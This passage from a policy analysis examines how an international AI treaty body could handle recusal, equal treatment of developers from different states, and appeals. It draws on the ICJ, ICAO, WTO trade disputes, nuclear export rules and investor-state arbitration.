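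None of this shows that judges take orders from their governments. A government chooses its own judge ad hoc and is unlikely to pick a lawyer known to disagree with it, so part of the 90% reflects selection. Judges from one country may also share a legal education. A study of nonunanimous votes also leaves out cases in which judges agreed despite political differences. In October 2018, the court, including the judge ad hoc chosen by the United States, unanimously ordered the United States to stop its sanctions from blocking medicine, food and aircraft safety parts for Iran. In March 2022, however, the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting.

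One partisan has more influence on a small panel than on a large one. Suppose a case is so close that each neutral judge is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, while a judge from one party's country votes for that country 90% of the time. The country would win 70% of such cases before a panel of three, but only 58% before a bench of fifteen. If a judge from the other party's country replaced one of the neutral judges, both figures would fall to 50%. A nationality bar is therefore most useful for panels of two or three people who review an application or hear an appeal.

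### Abstention at the Security Council

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on certain peaceful ways of settling it. Governments followed the rule at first. In 1947, Britain did not vote when the council urged it and Albania to take their dispute over mines in the Corfu Channel to the ICJ. The last clear case was in 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

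States have since avoided the rule easily. It doesn't cover binding measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, such as sanctions, and a government can call the matter a "situation" rather than a "dispute". In July 2015 Russia vetoed a proposal for an international tribunal on the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The duty to abstain did not apply because the proposal came under Chapter VII. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that a party to the dispute should have abstained, but nobody could make Russia do so. A recusal rule in an AI treaty would need someone other than the interested state to decide when it applies.

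### The ICAO Council and Flight MH17

The International Civil Aviation Organization enforces recusal more firmly. Its council of 36 governments runs the organization and decides disputes under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Article 84 of the treaty bars a council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party.

The members who do vote are not independent. Russian judge Kirill Gevorgian points out in *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* (2020) that they follow instructions from their governments. In a 1971 dispute between India and Pakistan, some members wanted to postpone the decision because their instructions had not arrived. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) also states that a council of state representatives is not a judicial institution in the proper sense.

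That judgment concerned Qatar's complaint against four states that had closed their airspace to its aircraft. Three of the four had council seats but could not vote. In June 2018 the other 33 members rejected the four states' preliminary objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. The objections would still have failed, by 23 to 7, if the three had voted for them. The council did not explain its decision, according to *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*. The ICJ nonetheless upheld the decision, finding that the procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced the requirements of fairness.

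In March 2025 the council considered a complaint by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain against Iran, whose forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 and killed all 176 people aboard. Each side had 30 minutes to present its case. According to Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), the members then voted by secret ballot without asking questions or deliberating. They rejected Iran's two objections together by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. This time the council did give reasons, but it changed one of them after the vote. In the adopted text, Britain could bring the claim as a state "concerned in a disagreement", but the certified decision described Britain as "specially affected". The two texts do differ, although Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting the decision.

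The council first ruled on the merits of a dispute on May 12, 2025, when it voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations in the downing of Flight MH17, as ICAO (2025) announced. All 298 people aboard died when a missile hit the plane over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. Australia, a council member, could not vote because it had brought the case with the Netherlands. Russia was not on the council because it had received only 80 of the 86 votes it needed for a seat in 2022, as FlightGlobal reported. The rule allowed Malaysia, another council member, to vote because it had not joined the case, even though its national airline had operated the flight and 43 of its citizens had died.

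Outsiders cannot check whether such interests affected the result. The UK Government's *MH17* mentions a "clear majority" but gives no figures. The council adopted its final decision on June 30, and ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for that day lists the closed part of the meeting as "Not available". Pezzano's *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (2026) reports that ICAO had still not published the decision in March 2026, although it appears in an annex to Russia's appeal to the ICJ.

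Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports that Russia's foreign ministry attributes the ruling to political motives and complains that the investigation took place under an "interested party", the Netherlands. According to the American Society of International Law, the appeal disputes the council's jurisdiction, standard of proof and handling of evidence. Barring the complainants from voting could not have answered the objection to evidence from the Dutch-led investigation. An AI council that recused a rival state could likewise still rely on test results from that state's laboratories, unless a neutral expert repeated the tests.

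Recusal can also leave a council unable to act. A majority of the ICAO Council is 19 votes, however many members have to sit out. Russia has brought a separate case against 37 states over airspace closures and aviation sanctions. Ten of the 37 won seats in the September 2025 election, going by Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Assembly elects new ICAO Council member states* (2025). If those ten sat out, 26 members could vote and 19 of them, or 73%, would have to agree, so any eight could prevent a decision by abstaining. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that the case may test the council's ability to approve a decision, but recommends keeping the voting rules.

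### Counting votes on a council of fifteen

Suppose a treaty had a council of fifteen decide on each training run, and approval required a majority. A US company applies. China and seven allies vote against, and the other seven members, including the United States, vote in favor. The table shows how recusal would affect the result.

| Who steps aside | For–against | Result if a majority of votes cast is enough | Result if approval takes 8 votes, a majority of all seats |
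|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7–8 | Refused | Refused |
| China | 7–7 | Refused | Refused |
| China and the United States | 6–7 | Refused | Refused |
| China and one ally | 7–6 | Approved | Refused |

If all the other members vote, recusing China alone does not change the result, because approval takes eight votes whether fifteen or fourteen are cast. The recusal can turn a defeat into a tie, but a tie is not a majority. It could change the result only if abstentions had produced a tie with China voting. Recusing both competitors removes one vote from each side, so it never changes which side has more.

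If approval takes a majority of all seats, recusal doesn't help the applicant. Even if China and all seven allies stepped aside, the seven remaining votes would fall short of the eight needed. MIRI's draft treaty is unclear on this point. The text on If Anyone Builds It refers to members "present and voting" for changes to the training thresholds, but says only that most other decisions require "a majority".

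A treaty could instead require a majority to refuse a training run. China's recusal would then change the outcome, because a 7 to 7 vote would let the run go ahead. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects inspections in a similar way. But an AI treaty with this rule would approve a run that half the voting members considered too dangerous, which is a serious drawback to preventing political refusals this way.

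Recusing a rival's allies as well would give more protection, if negotiators could agree on who they are. Loans and private promises are harder to identify than military alliances. The quorum also limits how many members can step aside. If the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia all did, the ten elected members would exactly meet the quorum in MIRI's draft, and one absence would stop all business. It therefore seems better to leave individual applications to technical reviewers, whom the agency can replace when they have a conflict of interest, and to have the council set only general rules.

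### Who counts as a competitor

The WTO and ICAO rules base most of their exclusions of people or states on who the parties are. An application for training approval has only one party, the applicant. China would not formally be a party to an American application, so a treaty would have to exclude it as a competitor and define "competitor".

A narrow definition might cover only states whose developers are within a year of the leader. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put the leading Chinese company around six months behind the United States and the next closest country probably a couple of years behind. On those figures, only the United States and China would be competitors. But French companies may also win customers when an American model is delayed. The United Arab Emirates has no leading developer, but an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI and would profit if OpenAI's competitors had to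 wait. Taiwan and the Netherlands have an interest in approval, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips used in training and the company that makes the machines needed to produce them is Dutch.

A definition of "competitor" that covered every state with an interest in the outcome would exclude most governments with AI expertise. It would also let applicants remove strict reviewers by calling their countries competitors. A workable rule might bar citizens of a short list of states, which the agency would update each year according to which states' companies had completed the largest training runs. The agency could require all other reviewers to disclose shares, past employers and research funding, and decide case by case whether to recuse them. The bar should also apply to citizens of the applicant's own state, because they may want even a dangerous run to succeed.

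Even the short list would exclude many of the best-qualified people. In 2022, about 42% of the leading authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, worked at institutions in the United States and 28% in China, according to MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. Excluding both countries would leave the agency 30% of this group to hire from, and many of those would prefer a company's salary. A bar based on citizenship would cause a different shortage, since many of the researchers in the United States come from China and a good number from India.

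The shortage of neutral reviewers would be worse for some tasks than for others. Competent engineers from Canada, Singapore or Brazil could check whether a run uses only approved methods, search the training data for forbidden texts, or test a data center's locks. Judging whether an unfamiliar training method is dangerous takes rarer knowledge. The agency could send written questions about such a method to American and Chinese specialists, without showing them the applicant's confidential material, and have neutral reviewers answer any objections the specialists raise. This would let a Chinese expert warn of a real danger in an American run without having the power to block it.

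Recusal would require governments that distrust each other's regulators to trust a third country's experts instead, which would not satisfy a Chinese government that wanted to see for itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that demands a challenge inspection may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. An American data center could similarly admit a Chinese observer, without access to the code, to confirm that inspectors had tested the machines they reported testing. If the inspectors came from Britain and Canada, the Chinese government would probably insist on at least an observer.

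## Equal treatment of developers from different states

Reviewers with no stake in the outcome can still hold one country's developers to a stricter standard than another's. Trade treaties address this through most-favored-nation treatment, the duty to treat each member state as well as any other state. In an AI treaty, the duty would protect developers. If the international body approved a French training run in a data center with ordinary locks, it could not refuse a similar Chinese run because its data center had the same kind of locks.

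National treatment is the duty to treat foreigners as well as one's own people. A separate duty forbids favoring one foreign country over another. If an American inspector refuses all foreign training runs over weak safeguards that the US regulator accepts at home, the United States violates the first duty but not the second. MIRI's November agreement, which lets Chinese and American inspectors refuse each other's runs, would need both duties. An international agency has no developers of its own, so a single duty to treat all member states' developers equally would be enough.

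Treating developers equally does not always mean treating them identically. For example, requiring fifty guards at every data center would be pointless for a room with sixteen chips. As the shrimp case showed, applying the same rule to all countries can be discriminatory when their conditions differ.

A ban on arbitrary decisions has a different purpose from a rule requiring equal treatment. An agency that decided applications by tossing a coin would favor no country, but its decisions would be arbitrary. An agency could also give a sensible reason for every refusal and still discriminate, by enforcing its strictest rules only against American developers.

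### The test in trade law

The main most-favored-nation rule for trade in goods is Article I:1 of the GATT. A complaining government has to show that another government gave some product an advantage, such as a lower tariff, that its own product is "like" that product, and that the other government did not extend the advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the complainant's product. It does not have to prove intent to discriminate.

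For a training run, the main advantage is approval, but a faster review, lighter conditions or early advice on how to pass would also count. An agency that approved one run would have to apply the same standard to later applicants, though it would not have to approve every later run.

Deciding which products are alike is harder. Trade judges usually compare their physical properties, uses, consumers' tastes and how customs officers classify them. Governments have sometimes drawn categories so narrowly that only one country's goods fit. In 1904 Germany lowered its tariff on brown or dappled cattle that were reared at least 300 meters above sea level and grazed for at least a month each year above 800 meters. Swiss farmers could meet these conditions, but Danish farmers could not. Around 1980 Spain began charging a 7% tariff on the type of coffee that Brazil mainly exported, while milder types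 entered duty-free. A GATT panel ruled for Brazil, partly because most people drink coffee as a blend of several types.

### Canadian cars and European seals

A rule can discriminate openly, by naming the countries it favors, or covertly, by looking neutral but favoring some countries in practice. Canada's rules on car imports discriminated covertly. Canada normally charged a 6.1% tariff on imported cars, but it exempted manufacturers that made cars in Canada, kept their Canadian production high enough relative to their Canadian sales, and used enough Canadian labor and parts. These manufacturers could import cars duty-free from any country entitled to Canada's normal tariff.

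Japan and the European Communities complained. The Appellate Body's report, the WTO's *Canada* (2000), explains that in practice each large company imported only its own cars and those of related companies. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Volvo had the exemption, while Toyota, Honda, Hyundai, BMW and others did not. Those without it could not qualify later, because Canada had closed the list in 1989 under its free trade agreement with the United States. Canada argued that its rule did not depend on where cars came from and that it should not be held responsible for companies' choices of supplier. The Appellate Body held that Article I:1 also covers discrimination in fact, and that Canada had violated it.

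An AI agency could make the same mistake by offering a quick review to any developer that had completed an approved training run before a certain date. The rule wouldn't mention any country, but it would permanently favor countries whose companies started early.

In the seal case, the EU had banned seal products in 2009, mainly because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel. The ban exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and from small hunts that protect fish stocks. Nearly all of Greenland's catch qualified for the indigenous exemption, while most of Canada's and Norway's came from commercial hunts and did not. As Conconi and Voon (2015) explain, the WTO panel found that this exemption broke the most-favored-nation rule because it favored Greenland over Canada and Norway. The panel also found that the exemption for managing fish stocks broke the national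 treatment rule because it favored the EU's own seal products over imports.

The EU argued on appeal that unequal effects are lawful if they come only from a legitimate distinction, here between indigenous and commercial seal hunting. The WTO agreement on technical regulations allows this defense. According to ASIL's *Sealing the Deal*, the Appellate Body decided in 2014 that the GATT's equality rules do not, and that the only test under those rules is whether a measure harms some countries' chances to compete. The EU could still invoke the GATT's public morals exception, but that defense also failed. The Appellate Body accepted the moral concern about seals but found that the EU had applied the exemption for indigenous hunts arbitrarily. In particular, the EU had not properly compared the risk to seals in indigenous and commercial hunts, as legal commentary on Mondaq notes.

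Copying the GATT rule into an AI treaty would be unwise, because almost any safety rule burdens some countries' developers more than others'. Trade negotiators could ban unequal effects so broadly because governments can invoke exceptions for health, morals and security, but a general security exception would do too much damage in an AI treaty. The drafters should therefore put the EU's defense into the equality rule itself, so that unequal effects are lawful if the reviewers show that they come entirely from a difference in risk.

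### When two training runs are alike

Two training runs are alike if they are similar enough in the ways that affect risk that the same rule should apply to both. Reviewers could use the table to compare runs.

| Feature | Two runs are alike if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Their totals, including the computation behind the starting model, are within a factor of three | A developer with better algorithms gets more ability from the same FLOP |
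| Evaluated capabilities | Tests predict the same level for each dangerous ability | The finished model does not exist yet, so reviewers have to test the starting model or smaller runs |
| Weight security | The same inspection would give both the same grade | Inspectors may grade differently |
| Release plans | Both developers will publish the weights, or neither will | Developers can change their plans after approval |
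| State control | A government has a similar degree of control over how each developer uses the model | The feature can become a substitute for nationality |

The factor of three corresponds to about a year of algorithmic progress at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Smaller differences in computation are weak evidence of which run is more dangerous.

State control is the feature most open to abuse. American reviewers could point out that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, and conclude that no private Chinese training run is comparable to an American one. But the US government can also pressure companies, as it did when it threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Since most governments have such powers in an emergency, reviewers should look for actual control, such as state ownership, managers appointed by a ministry, or a contract to build the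 model for military use.

Reviewers should also compare runs only on the features relevant to the ground for refusal. Otherwise they could almost always find some difference between two runs. If each of the five features had three equally common grades, and the features were unrelated to one another, two runs would match on all five only once in 243 times. Ten American and ten Chinese applications would give 100 pairs of one American and one Chinese run, and probably none would match on all five features. If the refusal concerned only weight security, about 33 pairs would match on that feature.

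### A closed model, an open-weight model and a state project

Suppose three developers each want to train a model using 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and tests predict that all three models will have the same abilities. A US company will keep its weights private and sell access through its own servers. A Chinese company will publish its weights for anyone to download. A government laboratory will train its model for a ministry and will not let outsiders use it.

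If the reviewers object to texts about making viruses more dangerous, they should apply the same limit to all three training runs, because the runs are alike in that respect.

If the concern is theft of the weights, the American run and the government run need equally good security. Theft matters much less for the Chinese run because the company intends to give the weights away. Security would still be useful until the company had tested the finished model, since it might find a danger and decide not to publish. But the risk of theft after release would not be a sensible reason to refuse the Chinese run.

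The Chinese run differs from the others if the concern is that nobody could withdraw the model once its weights are published. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Reviewers could therefore set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for models whose weights will be public, but they would have to apply it to American and French developers who publish weights too. The limit would still burden China more, because its leading companies publish their weights more often than the leading American ones. Under the GATT test from the seal case, this unequal effect alone would count as discrimination. Under the rule proposed here, reviewers could defend the limit by showing that publication adds enough risk to justify it. They should also consider a milder condition, such as allowing the training now and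 deciding on publication after testing the finished model.

Reviewers who worry about secret military use could reasonably demand the right to inspect how a government laboratory later uses its model, because no outside customer would see what the model does. They would have to apply the same condition to an American national laboratory and to a private company that trained a model under a military contract.

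### Ten applications from each state

Statistics will rarely prove that an agency is biased. Take the earlier example, in which an agency refuses four of ten American applications and one of ten Chinese applications of equal risk. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, asks how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if nationality made no difference. There are 15,504 ways to choose which five of the twenty applications the agency refuses. In 2,352 of them, at least four refusals fall on the Americans, and in another 2,352 at least four fall on the Chinese. The two-sided result is

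p = (2,352 + 2,352) / 15,504 ≈ 0.30.

This is twice the earlier figure of about 15%, which counted only splits against the Americans. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if p is below 0.05.

A high p-value does not show that the agency is fair. Suppose it refused American runs 40% of the time and equally safe Chinese runs 10% of the time. A sample of twenty applications would give a result below 0.05 in only about 15% of cases. To detect such a large bias four times out of five, the test would need about 38 applications from each state. If each state sent ten a year, this would take almost four years, during which the reviewers, rules and models would change. Companies that expected a refusal might also stop applying, which would make the agency's record look better than it was.

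A paired comparison of written decisions can show more with fewer cases. Suppose the agency refuses an American run because employees could copy the weights onto portable drives. The appeal panel looks for other applications with the same weakness and finds that the agency approved a Chinese one four months earlier. The agency may have a good explanation. The Chinese company may have searched everyone who left the building, or a theft in the meantime may have shown that the weakness was more serious than anyone thought. If the reviewers had learned something new, they should also have reopened the Chinese case. If the agency can't justify the difference on grounds of risk, the panel can find unequal treatment from this one pair, without determining anyone's motive.

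Several pairs can also provide statistical evidence. If the panel found six matched pairs in which the agency had approved one run and refused the other, and every refused run was American, a pattern that lopsided in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The panel would have to match the applications itself, before looking at the outcomes, because an applicant would pick the comparisons that help its case and no company should be allowed to read a competitor's file. As a further check, the panel could remove the names and give both files in a pair to a new team, although experts could probably guess who had submitted the largest runs.

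Paired comparisons depend on written reasons for approvals as well as refusals. They would also fail to reveal discrimination if a hostile state's inspectors refused every run from one country and no other country applied. National treatment would then be the only useful comparison, because the panel could still compare the refused runs with those the inspectors' own government had approved at home.

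### Mistaken approvals and equal caps

An equality rule could force regulators to repeat a mistaken approval. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves a training run that has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If the rule then entitled nine other developers to approval for equally risky runs, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten runs would cause serious harm would be almost 10%.

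Nobody should have a right to benefit from someone else's unlawful approval. The EU's courts apply this principle to the EU's own institutions. An AI agency that discovered it had approved a training run by mistake could refuse the next applicant, provided that it explained the mistake in writing, stopped the first run if it was still going, and applied the correct standard to everyone afterward. If the first run had already finished, its developer would keep the model, and the next applicant would have a real grievance, but approving another dangerous run would add to the danger. Reviewers could abuse this rule by claiming to discover a mistake just when a competitor asks for the same treatment. A correction would be more convincing if the agency had announced it before the competitor applied.

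A cap on computation raises a different problem, because an equal limit restricts the leading state most. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a company that was ready to use 10²⁶ would lose 99% of its planned computation, while a company that could use only 2 × 10²⁴ would lose half. American negotiators might compare this to Canada's car rules, which also looked neutral but favored some countries in practice.

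The comparison is weak because Canada's exemption depended on who imported the car, even when the cars were identical. The cap depends on the size of the training run, which is the best available sign of its risk, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is not comparable to one a hundredth that size. The cap can also benefit the leading state, because its companies keep the models they trained before the treaty and their competitors may never be allowed enough computation to match them. A state with better algorithms gains too, because its developers can train more capable models with the same number of FLOP. The United States might still reasonably want something in return for accepting the cap, but it should ask for this during the treaty negotiations, because an appeal panel hearing a dispute over one run cannot redistribute the burdens of the whole treaty.

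### Equal treatment and unequal trust

A government that has hidden a training run should expect more inspections than one that has always reported its runs. This would be difficult under a treaty that copied the GATT's wording. In the Canadian case, the panel read "unconditionally" as ruling out conditions based on the "situation or conduct" of the exporting country, and WTO judges left that reading in place on appeal. An AI treaty should allow conditions based on conduct, as long as the conduct is relevant to the risk and the same criteria apply to every state.

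Trade law allows some differences in treatment between states in the tariff preferences that rich countries give to poor ones. The EU once offered lower tariffs to twelve countries that had problems with illegal drugs. India complained because Pakistan was on the list. In 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the EU could distinguish between developing countries according to their needs, but not through a closed list with no criteria for adding others. Similarly, the IAEA can reduce routine inspections in countries that give it broader access and where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

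Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the right of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. But the treaty does not treat all parties equally, because it accepts nuclear weapons in the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article IV also does not oblige any particular country to sell a reactor to another. Similarly, an equal right to apply for training approval would be of little use to a developer that could not buy chips.

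Countries that export nuclear technology coordinate their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members generally refused to supply a country without recognized nuclear weapons status unless it accepted IAEA inspections at all its nuclear facilities. India could not meet this condition because it had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. In September 2008, after strong American pressure, the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt it. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

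There was a case for treating India better than Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons and was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and India had no comparable record. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could have based a general rule about exports and inspections on that difference, but it exempted India by name. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, and China continued to build reactors there, claiming that an older agreement covered them. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China objected and called for criteria that would apply to every state outside the treaty.

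If the United States wanted lighter reviews for British developers under an AI treaty, it should have to say which British practices justify them. A Chinese company using a data center with the same practices could then ask for the same review. The United States might dislike this, but exempting Britain by name would give China a good reason to demand an exemption for a country of its choice.

### The dispute at the WTO

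The United States no longer accepts unconditional most-favored-nation treatment in trade. In its December 2025 reform paper, USTR (2025) argued that the principle suited a time when governments expected economies to become more alike, and that countries must now "be able to treat different trading partners differently". It also complained that two countries usually cannot lower tariffs for each other without lowering them for everyone. A letter on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2025) objected that Congress had written the principle into US law and that the administration had not consulted Congress.

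The United States gave a longer defense in its March paper, *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), which also proposed a self-judging security exception. The paper notes that the country's first promise of equal treatment, to France in 1778, was conditional. If the United States gave a third country a privilege in return for a concession, France could have the privilege only by making the same concession. The United States kept this approach until 1923. It now wants WTO members to consider making equal treatment depend on factors such as open markets and transparency, so that countries that concede nothing cannot free-ride on others' concessions.

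The EU has also called for a review of the most-favored-nation principle and wants some agreements to benefit only the countries that join them. China wants to keep the principle as the foundation of the WTO and points out that 72% of world trade in goods still takes place on most-favored-nation terms (Kanth 2026, *WTO*). Alan Sykes observes in *Lessons for Designing a Better Trading System* (Freedom Frequency) that the United States has led the way in departing from the principle in practice.

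Trade ministers had a chance to address the dispute in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from March 26 to 30, 2026. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that they ended the conference without an overall declaration or agreement on their main priorities. The chair's summary in *MC14 Reactions* (2026) lists three decisions, on small economies, fisheries subsidies, and the treatment of developing countries under product and food-safety rules. The ministers ran out of time for a draft declaration and work plan on reform, and sent both back to Geneva.

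The talks there have continued with little progress. Kanth reports that many members want to reaffirm the WTO's basic principles, while a small group of industrialized countries wants to ask whether they still suit today's conditions. In October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the most-favored-nation (MFN) principle would require the United States to treat Britain and China the same (IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026)). Peter Ungphakorn judged that members were mostly keeping the discussion going until politics allowed real progress (Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026)). On November 30 the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028 (WTO's *Director-General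 urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)).

The American complaint about free riders would matter less in an AI treaty, because a state would have to accept the limits and inspections before its developers could benefit. Greer's complaint about Britain and China would matter more, because the US government would be very reluctant to promise Chinese developers of advanced AI the same treatment as British ones. But in trade the United States is mostly defending its freedom to restrict other countries' goods, while under an international key its own companies would also need Chinese approval. Without an equality rule, Chinese reviewers could approve a Russian training run and refuse an equally safe American one.

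## Who hears an appeal and who may bring one

An equality rule protects a refused developer only if someone other than the reviewers can decide whether the reviewers broke it. The table compares four kinds of appeal.

| Kind of appeal | Who may file | Who chooses the people who decide | What makes the ruling binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | The applicant | The head of the agency | The agency changes its own decision |
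| Political appeal to a council | Usually a member state | Each government on the council sends its own delegate | The council's authority over the agency |
| State-to-state adjudication | A government | The governments, or an official if they cannot agree | The treaty, often backed by permission to retaliate |
| Arbitration brought by a company | The company | Each side picks one arbitrator, and the third is a joint or outside choice | National courts, which can seize some of the state's property |

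Internal reconsideration takes few resources and keeps the applicant's secrets inside the agency. It works well for honest mistakes, since a second team can recount the dangerous texts in a training dataset, but it does little when the reviewer was following orders. Under MIRI's November agreement, a Chinese inspector's only superior is the Chinese government, so a US company appealing a politically motivated denial would be asking that government to overrule its own policy.

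A council of governments can make bargains that judges can't, such as approving an American training run and a Chinese one together. But its members vote according to their interests, as they did in the ICAO cases, and a bargain does not settle whether the refusal was justified. A refused applicant who wants a ruling on that question needs judges or arbitrators.

### From consultation to adoption at the WTO

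Only governments can bring a complaint at the WTO. A case begins with a written request for consultations, which identifies the disputed measure and the legal basis for the complaint. If the talks don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining government may request a panel from the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members.

The accused government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs on November 24, 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). In February, China had blocked an EU request about patent licensing.

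WTO staff then suggest panelists. Under the WTO rules, if the two sides have not agreed on names after 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint the panel, so a government cannot stop a case by rejecting every candidate.

Either side may appeal the panel's report on points of law. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the final report unless all members present agree to reject it. Adoption is practically automatic because the winning side would have to agree to the rejection. Before 1995, a losing government could block a report by itself.

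### How the Appellate Body emptied

The Dispute Settlement Body also appoints the members of the Appellate Body. Any one government can block an appointment by objecting, because the negotiators who ended vetoes over rulings in 1994 did not end them for appointments.

The United States opposed the reappointment of a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body in 2016 and has blocked all new appointments since 2017, under presidents of both parties. Members serve four-year terms, so the body shrank without any vote to close it. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020), the terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

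The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body invented obligations that governments had never accepted. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five more specific objections:

- The Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline.
- Members continued to work on cases after their terms had ended.
- It gave opinions on issues that it did not need to decide.
- It reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws.
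- It claimed that its reports should serve as precedents.

Drafters of an AI treaty could deal with most of these complaints, for example by stating whether rulings set precedents. The broader complaint is harder to answer, because any judge who interprets a vague rule will sometimes surprise the governments that signed the treaty.

At the November 2026 meeting, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States again refused. It said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019. *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche, 2025) expects the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

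### Appeals into the void

WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. Because there is nobody to hear appeals, a losing government can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing it, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void".

In January 2026, in a case brought by China, a WTO panel found that American tax credits for clean energy discriminated against imports, and recommended that the United States withdraw them by October 1 (ARY News, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*). On February 24, the United States appealed to the Appellate Body and, at the same meeting, blocked appointments to it for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) argues that the episode shows how governments that demand stricter subsidy rules for others can break the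 existing ones without meaningful consequences.

Other governments also appeal into the void. The European Union wants the Appellate Body restored, but in November 2025 it and Indonesia both appealed a ruling against EU duties on Indonesian steel. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead. By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings this way, according to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*.

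An AI treaty could avoid this problem by keeping judges in office until their successors take over and by making the first ruling final if no appeal body can sit. At an information session in October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, but they have not yet adopted the change.

### The interim arbitration arrangement

In 2020, the EU and 15 other WTO members, including China, agreed on a substitute for appeals in disputes among themselves. WTO rules have always allowed two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration if both consent. The *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), or MPIA, uses this option to recreate the appeal stage.

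The participants promise to sign an arbitration agreement within 60 days after the WTO sets up a panel, before either side knows who will win. If one of them wants to appeal, the panel suspends its proceedings before it circulates its report to all WTO members. Three arbitrators, taken in rotation from a pool of ten, then hear the appeal. Both governments have agreed in advance that the award is final, so the WTO's members do not vote on it. If the loser does not comply, the usual rules on retaliation apply. A government may leave the arrangement, but any arbitration agreement it has already signed remains in effect.

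Each participant may nominate one candidate for the pool of arbitrators, and all participants must agree on its composition. A similar rule left the Appellate Body without members, but the text sets no fixed terms for the arbitrators, so the old ones would probably stay if one participant objected to new names.

When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement grew to 62 WTO members, with 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026)). This count includes the EU and each of its 27 member states. The ministers' statement of March 2026 does not list the United States or India as participants (the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026)).

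Participants have rarely used the MPIA. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*). The second, in July 2025, concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights (International Arbitration 2025, a law firm's note). The arbitrators reversed part of a panel report that had favored China. The arrangement may still be effective despite the low number of awards, because a government that cannot escape a ruling has more reason to settle or accept the panel's report.

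The United States and China could make the same kind of promise about AI training, but they would have to make it before either one refused to approve a training run, because a state that had already refused would gain nothing by agreeing to arbitrate.

### Companies that sue governments

Investor-state arbitration lets a company sue a state without help from its own government, but only if the state being sued has consented. Each state in an investment treaty usually consents in advance to claims by any qualifying investor from the other, and a company gives its own consent by filing a claim. Under the convention that created the World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID, neither side can withdraw its consent once both have given it. If a government refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the chair of ICSID's governing council can do so after 90 days, so a government cannot stop a case by blocking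 appointments, as the United States did with WTO appeals.

Member states must enforce the financial part of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. A company can therefore try to collect from the losing state's commercial property in many countries, although embassies and military equipment are normally protected.

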